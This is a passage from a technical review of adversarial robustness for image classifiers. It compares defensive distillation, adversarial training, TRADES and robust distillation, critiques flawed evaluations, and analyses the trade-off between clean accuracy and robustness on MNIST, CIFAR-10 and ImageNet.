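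Distillation performs worse against PGD than against FGSM, which is expected because iterative attacks are usually stronger than one-step attacks. This result doesn't rule out gradient masking, because Gerhart and Iyangar report no transfer attack and no results at different epsilons. The hybrid also needs to be tested against an attack that computes the gradient as if JPEG compression did nothing, which Athalye and colleagues had already used to defeat JPEG compression on ImageNet. At most, the medical study shows that adversarial training stopped more of one unspecified set of attacks than distillation did. It doesn't show which defence has the better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, because it gives no clean accuracy for distillation.

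### FGSM against distilled MNIST networks

Sen, Sen and Chatterjee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, provide much more detail. They distilled an MNIST network at $T = 100$ and measured its accuracy under FGSM on 10,000 test images:

| Epsilon | Undefended | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.98% | 92.91% |
| 0.007 | 96.50% | 92.75% |
| 0.01 | 96.25% | 92.65% |
| 0.02 | 95.85% | 92.75% |
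| 0.03 | 95.25% | 92.46% |
| 0.05 | 93.66% | 92.16% |
| 0.1 | 85.56% | 92.11% |
| 0.2 | 54.05% | 91.31% |
| 0.3 | 27.27% | 91.11% |

The last row contains two errors. For the undefended network, the paper gives a count of 2,727 correct images but an accuracy of 27.67%. For the distilled network, it gives an accuracy of 91.11% but a count of 9,291, the same as for clean images. Whichever figure is correct, the distilled network's accuracy hardly changes with epsilon. FGSM at an epsilon of 0.3 turned 6,971 of the undefended network's correct answers into errors, and at most 180 of the distilled network's.

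Such a flat curve is a strong warning sign, because Carlini and Wagner had fooled distilled MNIST networks with an average change of only 0.18, well below the largest epsilon here. Sen and colleagues don't say which network they used to make the adversarial examples. It is much more likely to have been the distilled network, in which case underflow would explain the result. If they used the undefended network, the result would be real evidence of robustness to transfer, but it would contradict Ross and Doshi-Velez, who found distilled networks no better than undefended ones on transferred examples.

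Distillation also reduced clean accuracy by an unusually large amount, adding 407 errors, compared with 46 in Papernot and colleagues' original MNIST experiment. The undefended network was more accurate than the distilled one at every epsilon up to 0.05. Sen and colleagues describe the undefended network's layers and its ten passes through the data, but they don't confirm that the distilled network had the same design and training.

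A very similar public experiment suggests that the loss may come from using a smaller student network. The OECD's *Adversarial Example Attack and Defense* is a catalogue entry for MNIST code that the organisation hasn't vetted. The code also distils at $T = 100$, and its student has half as many filters in each layer as the undefended network. Clean accuracy was 97.08% for the undefended network and 90.33% for the distilled one. White-box FGSM at 0.3 lowered these to 24.84% and 88.01%, respectively.

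A programming error in the same code produced what looks like a warning sign of gradient masking. The ten-step iterative attack left the undefended network with 30.54% accuracy, more than FGSM did, although that network had no defence to mask its gradient. The code computes the gradient once, reuses it at every step, and stops after nine steps of one-tenth of epsilon, so the attack is equivalent to FGSM with 90% of the permitted change. A third attack, which adds momentum, reuses the gradient in the same way and left the network with 30.10% accuracy. Agreement between the three attacks is therefore not evidence that the distilled network is robust.

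### 0.79, 0.55 and 0.87 on CIFAR-10

Sarkar, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, report an apparently large benefit from distillation. A ResNeXt-50 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.79 to 0.55 after an FGSM attack. With distillation, accuracy "improved significantly to 0.87".

The last figure, 0.87, is higher than the undefended network's accuracy without an attack. FGSM normally can't raise a network's accuracy except through label leaking, so the distilled network's clean accuracy was probably at least 0.87. At least eight of the 32 points between 0.55 and 0.87 would then come from better clean accuracy rather than robustness. Distillation alone is unlikely to explain those eight points, since Papernot and colleagues gained less than half a point from it on CIFAR-10.

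The more likely explanation is a difference in training. Sarkar and colleagues used a ResNet-101 as the teacher and the smaller ResNeXt-50 as the student, and they describe ten passes through the data at $T = 100$. They don't give matching details for the undefended ResNeXt-50. If only one network started from ImageNet-pretrained weights, for example, or one trained for longer, the comparison would partly measure that difference.

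Their method also differs from defensive distillation in that the teacher and student have different designs, as in Hinton and colleagues' compression method, and the training loss adds a distillation term to the ordinary loss on hard labels. They don't state the temperature at which they ran the student after training, or whether they generated the adversarial examples from the student, the teacher or the undefended network.

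They tested epsilons from 0 to 0.3 but don't say which one corresponds to the 0.55 or the 0.87. The scale of the epsilons is also uncertain. For their ImageNet experiments, both this paper and that of Sen and colleagues state that an epsilon of 0.02 changes a pixel by about 1 on the 0–255 scale. That is right for standardised inputs, as in UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, a University of Amsterdam exercise with a closely matching set-up, but for inputs scaled to 0–1 the change would be about 5. If the CIFAR-10 inputs were standardised too, an epsilon of 0.3 would change a pixel by roughly 19 brightness levels. If they were scaled to 0–1, it would be about 77.

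Sarkar and colleagues conclude that distillation resists FGSM but fails against the Carlini and Wagner attack. This agrees with earlier research, but their results for the Carlini and Wagner attack are doubtful. In their ImageNet experiments, they ran both attacks on three undefended networks at ten epsilons. The two attacks produced the same top-1 error rate, to the hundredth of a percentage point, in all 30 cases. The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for a small change over many iterations, so it shouldn't reproduce the results of FGSM, which takes a single step. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are mostly the same and leave the reason to future work. Until someone explains the match, it is unclear what their Carlini and Wagner results on CIFAR-10 measure.

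### A minimum report

Readers could interpret comparisons like these if each study reported at least the following:

1. The attacker's goal, knowledge and limit, with epsilon on a stated pixel scale. Carlini and colleagues point out that without such a threat model, no experiment can properly contradict a claim of robustness.
2. Clean accuracy for an undefended, a distilled and an adversarially trained network with the same design, data, starting weights and number of passes. A fourth network, trained on hard labels at the same high temperature, would separate the effect of the temperature from that of the teacher.
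3. The temperature during training and use, the epsilon of the training examples, and the network that produced them.
4. Accuracy on examples made from the defended network itself and on examples from an undefended network that played no part in the defence.
5. The number of images attacked and misclassified at each epsilon, from zero up to the point where accuracy should reach chance. For the distilled network, the number of images that the attack left unchanged would expose underflow directly.
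6. An iterative attack, with its steps and restarts, and an attack adapted to the defence. On a distilled network, the adapted attack should work from the logits.

Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image and then averaging over the images. If one attack fools a network on half of the images and a second attack fools it on the other half, each leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image.

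Adapting the attack takes the most thought, because it depends on how the defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) adapts attacks to thirteen defences, usually by finding a loss that gradient descent can optimise. The paper concludes that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong attack of this kind, but not that the underlying techniques are worthless.

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports several of the other, fairly routine checks for its own defences. White-box attacks were stronger than black-box ones, PGD was stronger than FGSM, and adding steps made the attacks stronger. The defences were about as accurate under AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes the gradient-free Square attack, as under a purely gradient-based attack.

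## The cost in clean accuracy and the choice of defence

A defence that passes every robustness test can still be a poor choice if it makes too many mistakes on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training usually adds such mistakes on datasets harder than MNIST. For example, PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by 7.9 points. Researchers disagree about whether the loss comes from the images themselves or from how networks learn from a limited number of them.

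### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

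An attacker who can change each feature by up to $\epsilon = 0.06$ can move the mean of every weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. Averaging the weak features then gives the correct label only 0.13% of the time. The same change hardly affects $x_1$, so a classifier that uses $x_1$ alone scores 95% with or without the attack. Its clean accuracy is almost five points lower than that of the averaging classifier.

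No cleverer classifier can avoid this cost. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a −1 example. If its $x_1$ is +1, the attacked example looks like a clean −1 example with a misleading $x_1$, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Suppose a classifier gets a share $a$ of the clean examples with a misleading $x_1$ wrong, and a share $b$ of the rest. Then

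$$\text{clean error} = 0.05a + 0.95b, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = 0.95a + 0.05b$$

For a given clean error, the classifier is most robust when all its mistakes are on the misleading examples. Each percentage point of clean error then adds at most 19 points of robust accuracy, so robust accuracy can't exceed 19% at 99% clean accuracy, or 76% at 96%.

More training data wouldn't change these limits, because they follow from the distribution itself. The example shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict in principle, but it doesn't show whether photographs have this structure.

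### How far apart real images are

Adversarial training would have to lose accuracy if images from different classes were so similar that an attacker could turn one into another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether images are this similar in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring the distance between images of different classes, defined as the largest difference at any single input value.

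| Dataset | Closest test and training images | Closest pair within the training set | Usual epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The SVHN figures leave out three faulty training images. In every dataset, the classes are more than two epsilons apart.

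Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any distribution with this separation. It assigns an image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. If the CIFAR-10 figure held for every possible image, an image changed by 0.031 would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier would still be right. However, building this classifier would require every image that each class could contain, and a training set can't supply them all.

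Yang and colleagues object that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution aren't separated, because noise makes them overlap, and conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. But their measurements can't rule out such a distribution. With 10,000 weak features, two random examples almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one feature. A dataset of any realistic size would therefore appear well separated for an epsilon of 0.06, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the underlying distribution. They acknowledge that they measured samples rather than the distribution. Their result does rule out the simplest explanation for the trade-off, that benchmark images of different classes are close enough for an attacker's perturbations to make them indistinguishable.

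Even when a robust classifier exists, a network may not be able to learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm always learns to classify clean inputs perfectly. It argues that learning the robust classifier still takes more data.

The experiments of Yang and colleagues also point to poor generalization. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had enough capacity to classify about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but it classified only 43.5% of attacked test images correctly. On clean images, the figures were 99.8% and 83.5%. Dropout helped on SVHN, where it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its PGD accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. It helped less on CIFAR-10, where it raised the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained network by 1.7 points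 but lowered its PGD accuracy by 0.4 points.

### When correct examples make a model worse

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that adding correctly labelled examples can lower accuracy when data are scarce, even if a perfect model exists. In a simplified version of their linear example, there are two inputs and the correct output equals the first, so the correct weights are (1, 0).

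1. Before the extra example, the training data don't vary in either input. The learning rule picks the smallest weights that fit, which are (0, 0).
2. The defender adds one example in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1.
3. The smallest weights that fit it are (0.5, 0.5). The first weight is now closer to correct, but the second has gone from correct to wrong.
4. Suppose that in real use the second input has a mean square of 10 and the first a mean square of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The expected squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 10 = 2.75$.

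A second, different example would determine both weights and remove the error. In this account, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it adds constraints without enough data to determine the rest of the model, and the drop should shrink as data increase.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between PGD and standard training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training can help clean accuracy when data are few and hurt it when they are plentiful. The two results are compatible if the gap first widens and then narrows as data are added, as Min and colleagues derived for weak attackers in a theoretical study from the same year.

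Unlabelled images also reduce the cost. In robust self-training, the defender trains an ordinary network, uses it to label extra images, and then trains a new network adversarially on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 extra images and a 20-step attack at 8/255:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
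| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images also improved the undefended network, so the fair comparison is between its 96.4% and the PGD-trained network's 91.8%. With the extra images, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 without them. A shortage of data therefore explains a good part of the loss on CIFAR-10, but this experiment doesn't show whether still more data would remove the rest.

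### Training epsilon, clean share and the TRADES weight

A defender can trade clean accuracy against robustness by changing the training epsilon or the share of clean images in each batch. Mehra, Thakar and Tokekar (2026) varied both in *Adversarial Training Using FGSM Attack for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained small networks for 5 to 10 epochs at ten epsilons from 0.05 to 0.5, with clean images making up 25%, 30%, 50% or 60% of the training mix, and attacked each network at the epsilon used to train it.

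On MNIST, epsilon affected FGSM accuracy far more than the mix did. At an epsilon of 0.05, accuracy was about 96% for the three mixes with the most attacked images. At 0.15 it ranged from 61% to 75%, and from 0.3 upwards it was below 10% for nearly every mix. The small networks and short training probably caused this drop, since Papernot and colleagues' FGSM-trained network misclassified only 0.91% of FGSM examples at 0.3.

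Mehra and colleagues recommend a clean share of 50% or 60%, but their main score can't support a choice between training mixes because it weights clean and FGSM accuracy in the same proportions as the mix. A network with 90% clean accuracy and 50% FGSM accuracy would score 74% at a clean share of 60% but only 60% at a clean share of 25%.

The CIFAR-10 results have a more serious problem. With equal shares, the combined score rose from 46% at an epsilon of 0.05 to about 71% at 0.5. At 0.5, true accuracy on attacked images can't exceed the 10% expected from guessing, so even perfect clean accuracy would give a combined score of only 55%. FGSM must have missed most of the errors, through label leaking or another form of gradient masking. These networks therefore can't be used to measure how much a larger training epsilon reduces accuracy.

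TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, has an explicit control. It starts from the observation that an attacked image can end up misclassified in two ways: the network already gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the clean image right but changes its answer within epsilon. The loss has a term for each:

$$J(x, y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x),\, q(x')\big)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the network's probabilities on the clean image and $q(x')$ is its probabilities on an attacked version. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. Only the first term uses the true label. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on keeping the network's answer the same throughout the permitted region, whether or not that answer is right.

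Yang and colleagues trained networks at three values of $\beta$. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD at the usual epsilon for the dataset.

| Dataset | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 99.26% / 96.60% | 98.96% / 96.66% | 97.54% / 93.68% |
| MNIST, larger network | 99.58% / 98.10% | 99.57% / 98.54% | 99.59% / 98.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.96% / 43.66% | 85.55% / 46.63% | 84.46% / 48.58% |
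| Restricted ImageNet | 92.27% / 79.90% | 90.75% / 82.28% | 88.92% / 82.13% |

Restricted ImageNet is the only case where clean accuracy roughly trades off against robustness, and even there, raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points without improving robustness. The larger MNIST network gained robustness without losing clean accuracy, while the smaller one lost both clean and robust accuracy at a $\beta$ of 6. The right $\beta$ depends on the network's capacity and the dataset, so a defender has to search for it.

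### CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares its entries with undefended networks. Among 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most robust has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The average is 87.49% for clean accuracy and 53.44% for robust accuracy. The newest entry dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind current research.

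The leading network is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended one, which scores 99.5%. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. For 41 of the 98 networks, Bunzel found a published clean accuracy for an undefended network of identical design, and the average gap was 7.9 points. PGD training reduced the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network by the same amount in 2017. Bunzel took the undefended figures from papers and code repositories instead of retraining the networks, so differences in training recipes may affect individual comparisons.

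The best defences have improved mainly through more data and larger networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists 43.21% robust accuracy for Wong and colleagues' fast FGSM-trained network and 70.69% for a 2023 network trained with synthetic images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. They trained with the TRADES loss at a $\beta$ of 5, using 300 million distinct synthetic images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

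Some of their gain came from using the same compute to train a smaller model on more images. With the 2023 network's compute budget, a model about a third of its size scored 71.59%. Most of the remaining two points came from a larger budget. A network trained only on synthetic images still reached 71.7%, so the extra images do more than supplement the real ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses the image generator's internal features as a training signal, which improves both clean and robust accuracy.

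Defenders with less compute get much lower accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists a 2025 method at 82.27% clean and 50.75% robust accuracy on a PreActResNet-18, a comparatively small network.

The leading entry uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which the defender adds after adversarial training. It replaces feature values close to their average with the average, so small variations no longer pass through the network. The gradient is zero within that range, which could also hinder gradient-based attacks and make the model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack partly guards against this by including the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse would be a better test.

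Scaling alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Three members of their team then classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the labelled object was no longer visible or the image now showed something else.

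The human study is small, but it matters for the dispute over the trade-off. Yang and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues both assume that a permitted change does not alter the correct label. At 8/255, that appears to be false for about 7% of test images when the attack targets a strong network. Bartoldson and colleagues found in preliminary tests that attacks during training can also create invalid images. A network that trains on them learns some wrong labels, which could reduce its clean accuracy however much data it has.

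### The break-even attack share

Whether robustness is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker has altered a share $q$ of all inputs. Let $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ be the clean accuracy that a defence costs and $\Delta_{\text{robust}}$ the robust accuracy that it adds. The defence loses $(1-q)\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ on ordinary inputs and gains $q\Delta_{\text{robust}}$ on attacked ones. The two are equal at

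$$q^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} + \Delta_{\text{robust}}}$$

PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network by 7.9 points and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD by 42.3 points, from 3.5% to 45.8%. The defended and undefended networks are equally accurate overall when $7.9/(7.9+42.3)$, or 15.7%, of inputs are attacks. If 10% are attacks, the undefended network gets 86.0% of all inputs right and the defended one 83.2%. At 20%, the undefended network gets 76.9% right and the defended one 79.0%.

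| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean points lost | Robust points gained | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, simple network | 13.3 | 42.9 | 23.7% |
| PGD training, wide network | 7.9 | 42.3 | 15.7% |
| PGD training with 500,000 extra images | 4.6 | 58.2 | 7.3% |
| Leading RobustBench network | 5.9 | 75.3 | 7.3% |
| FGSM training, wide network | 4.9 | −3.5 | None |

The RobustBench row compares the top-ranked network with the best undefended network, whose accuracy under attack is assumed to be 0%. The FGSM-trained network suffered catastrophic overfitting, which left it less accurate than the undefended network on both clean and attacked inputs, so it is the worse choice whatever share of inputs is attacked.

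Testing with a weak attack can reverse the ranking of the defences. If the defender measures robustness with FGSM alone, FGSM training appears to gain 62.4 points and break even at 7.3%, while PGD training appears to gain only 23.4 points and break even at 25.2%.

The result for defensive distillation depends even more on the attack. On MNIST at $T = 20$, distillation lowered clean accuracy by 0.46 points. Papernot and McDaniel's white-box FGSM test at $T = 100$ suggested a gain in robustness of about 86 points, and combining the two figures gives a break-even share of roughly 0.5%. On transferred examples, distilled networks did no better than undefended ones. If they did equally well, the break-even share is 100%, and if they did worse, distillation lowers overall accuracy at any share of adversarial inputs. If the slight gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 wasn't due to chance, it would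 be a reason to distil the network even with no attacker.

The formula gives all errors equal weight. If an error on an attacked input does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary one, $\Delta_{\text{robust}}$ must be multiplied by $k$. For the wide PGD-trained network, the break-even share falls from 15.7% to 1.8% when $k$ is 10 and to about 0.2% when $k$ is 100. A defender might therefore accept the loss in clean accuracy to protect a payment system, but would not accept it for sorting holiday photographs. Yang and colleagues argue for caution with the example of a self-driving car, which constantly meets ordinary street signs but rarely meets adversarial ones.

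The formula also assumes that attacks fall on random inputs, but real attackers choose when and what to attack. A robust accuracy of 45.8% means the attack still succeeds on more than half of the images. If the results for different images are independent, an attacker who can try five of them has a 98% chance of fooling the network at least once. If the attacker needs only one success, the defence is worth far less than a gain of 42.3 points suggests. It could be worth more if it makes attacks difficult enough to discourage some attackers.

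Attackers do not have to keep to the limit that the defender trained against. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) tested the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues with an attack that limits the Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each input value. The defended network's accuracy under this attack was 45.7%, compared with 66% for an undefended network of the same design, so the defence lowered accuracy on these attacked images as well as on clean ones.

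### Training costs

Defensive distillation requires two full training runs, while FGSM training adds at least one gradient pass to every step. An efficient implementation of FGSM training needs two passes per step, because a single pass over the clean images can supply both the pixel gradients for the attack and the weight gradients for the clean half of the loss. Computing these gradients separately takes three passes, which may be why Ross and Doshi-Velez measured nearly three times the usual time per batch.

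PGD training with $k$ steps needs about $k$ extra passes. With the ten-step attack now common on CIFAR-10, each training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. The factor is below eleven, probably because the attack needs gradients only for the pixels, not for the weights. Wong and colleagues' random-start method avoids most of this extra compute, but its network had the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, 43.21%, of the ten RobustBench networks that *Auto-ART* tested.

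Defensive distillation and FGSM adversarial training take about the same amount of compute. FGSM training with a random start and a check for catastrophic overfitting is the better choice, because distillation adds almost no robustness to adversarial examples transferred from other models.

### Robust distillation

Robust distillation uses a teacher to improve adversarial training, in the hope of losing less clean accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues proposed an early version, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), in 2019. The teacher is itself adversarially trained, and the student learns to give the teacher's clean-image answer on an attacked image. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, write the basic loss as

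$$(1-\alpha)\,J(x, y) + \alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),\, P(x)\big)$$

where $P(x)$ is the teacher's set of probabilities for the clean image, $S(x')$ is the student's for the attacked one, $\tau$ is the distillation temperature, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Defensive distillation never shows the student an attacked image. Here the student practises on attacked images throughout training, so its robustness needn't depend on a saturated softmax.

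DARD changes the method in two ways. The teacher's soft labels draw on its answers to both clean and attacked images, and a modified PGD attack shifts its attention during the attack from images that the network still classifies correctly towards those it already gets wrong. Zou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students with a ResNet-56 teacher:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
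|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.49% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 75.01% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 81.33% | 49.68% | 46.63% | 58.59% | 20.85% |
| ARD | 84.01% | 50.71% | 45.78% | 59.50% | 21.54% |
| DARD | 83.56% | 52.63% | 47.75% | 61.13% | 23.44% |

On CIFAR-10, ARD recovered 2.7 of the 12.2 points of clean accuracy lost through PGD training, but was 0.9 points less accurate than PGD training under AutoAttack. DARD improved on PGD training by 2.2 points on clean images and 1.1 points under AutoAttack. Using the AutoAttack figures, the break-even share falls from 20.7% for PGD training to 17.2% for either form of distillation. These improvements are modest, and the student is still about ten points less accurate on clean images than the undefended network.

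Zou and colleagues attribute the gain to the robustness of a larger teacher. But in its original CIFAR form, ResNet-56 has more layers than ResNet-18 and far fewer weights, so the soft labels may matter more than the teacher's size. Similar results are also possible without a teacher. The 2025 method listed in *Robust Alignment* gave a similar small network 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points more than DARD, with clean accuracy 1.3 points lower.

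Robust distillation also doesn't save training time, because the defender has to train the teacher adversarially and then attack the student at every step. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* tries to avoid the second expense by training the student on clean images only. It has four teachers, each trained against a different attack, and averages their answers with weights

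$$w_i = \frac{1 + c_i}{\sum_j (1 + c_j)}$$

where $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between the logits of teacher $i$ and those of the student. The weights are meant to favour the most reliable teacher for each image. But the formula never uses the true label, so it favours the teacher that agrees most with the student, even when both are wrong. The preference is also mild. If one teacher has a similarity of 1 and the other three 0.5, their weights are 0.31 and 0.23.

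On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the student's reported accuracy was 91.19% on clean images and 89.92% under PGD at an epsilon of 0.1, compared with 91.41% and 15.30% for an undefended network. Taken at face value, these results mean that the defence lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and would improve overall accuracy if more than about 0.3% of inputs were attacked.

There are good reasons to doubt those numbers. The experiment's description suggests that the attacks were generated on one network and tested on a copy of the same design, so the results may not measure white-box robustness. The teacher trained on FGSM scored higher on FGSM examples (97.34%) than on clean images (92.09%), which is a sign of label leaking. On MNIST, some tables give the student's clean accuracy as 97.66%, but another gives it as 98.89% and lists 97.66% for the undefended network. That difference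 of 1.2 points is larger than the whole drop in clean accuracy reported on Fashion-MNIST.
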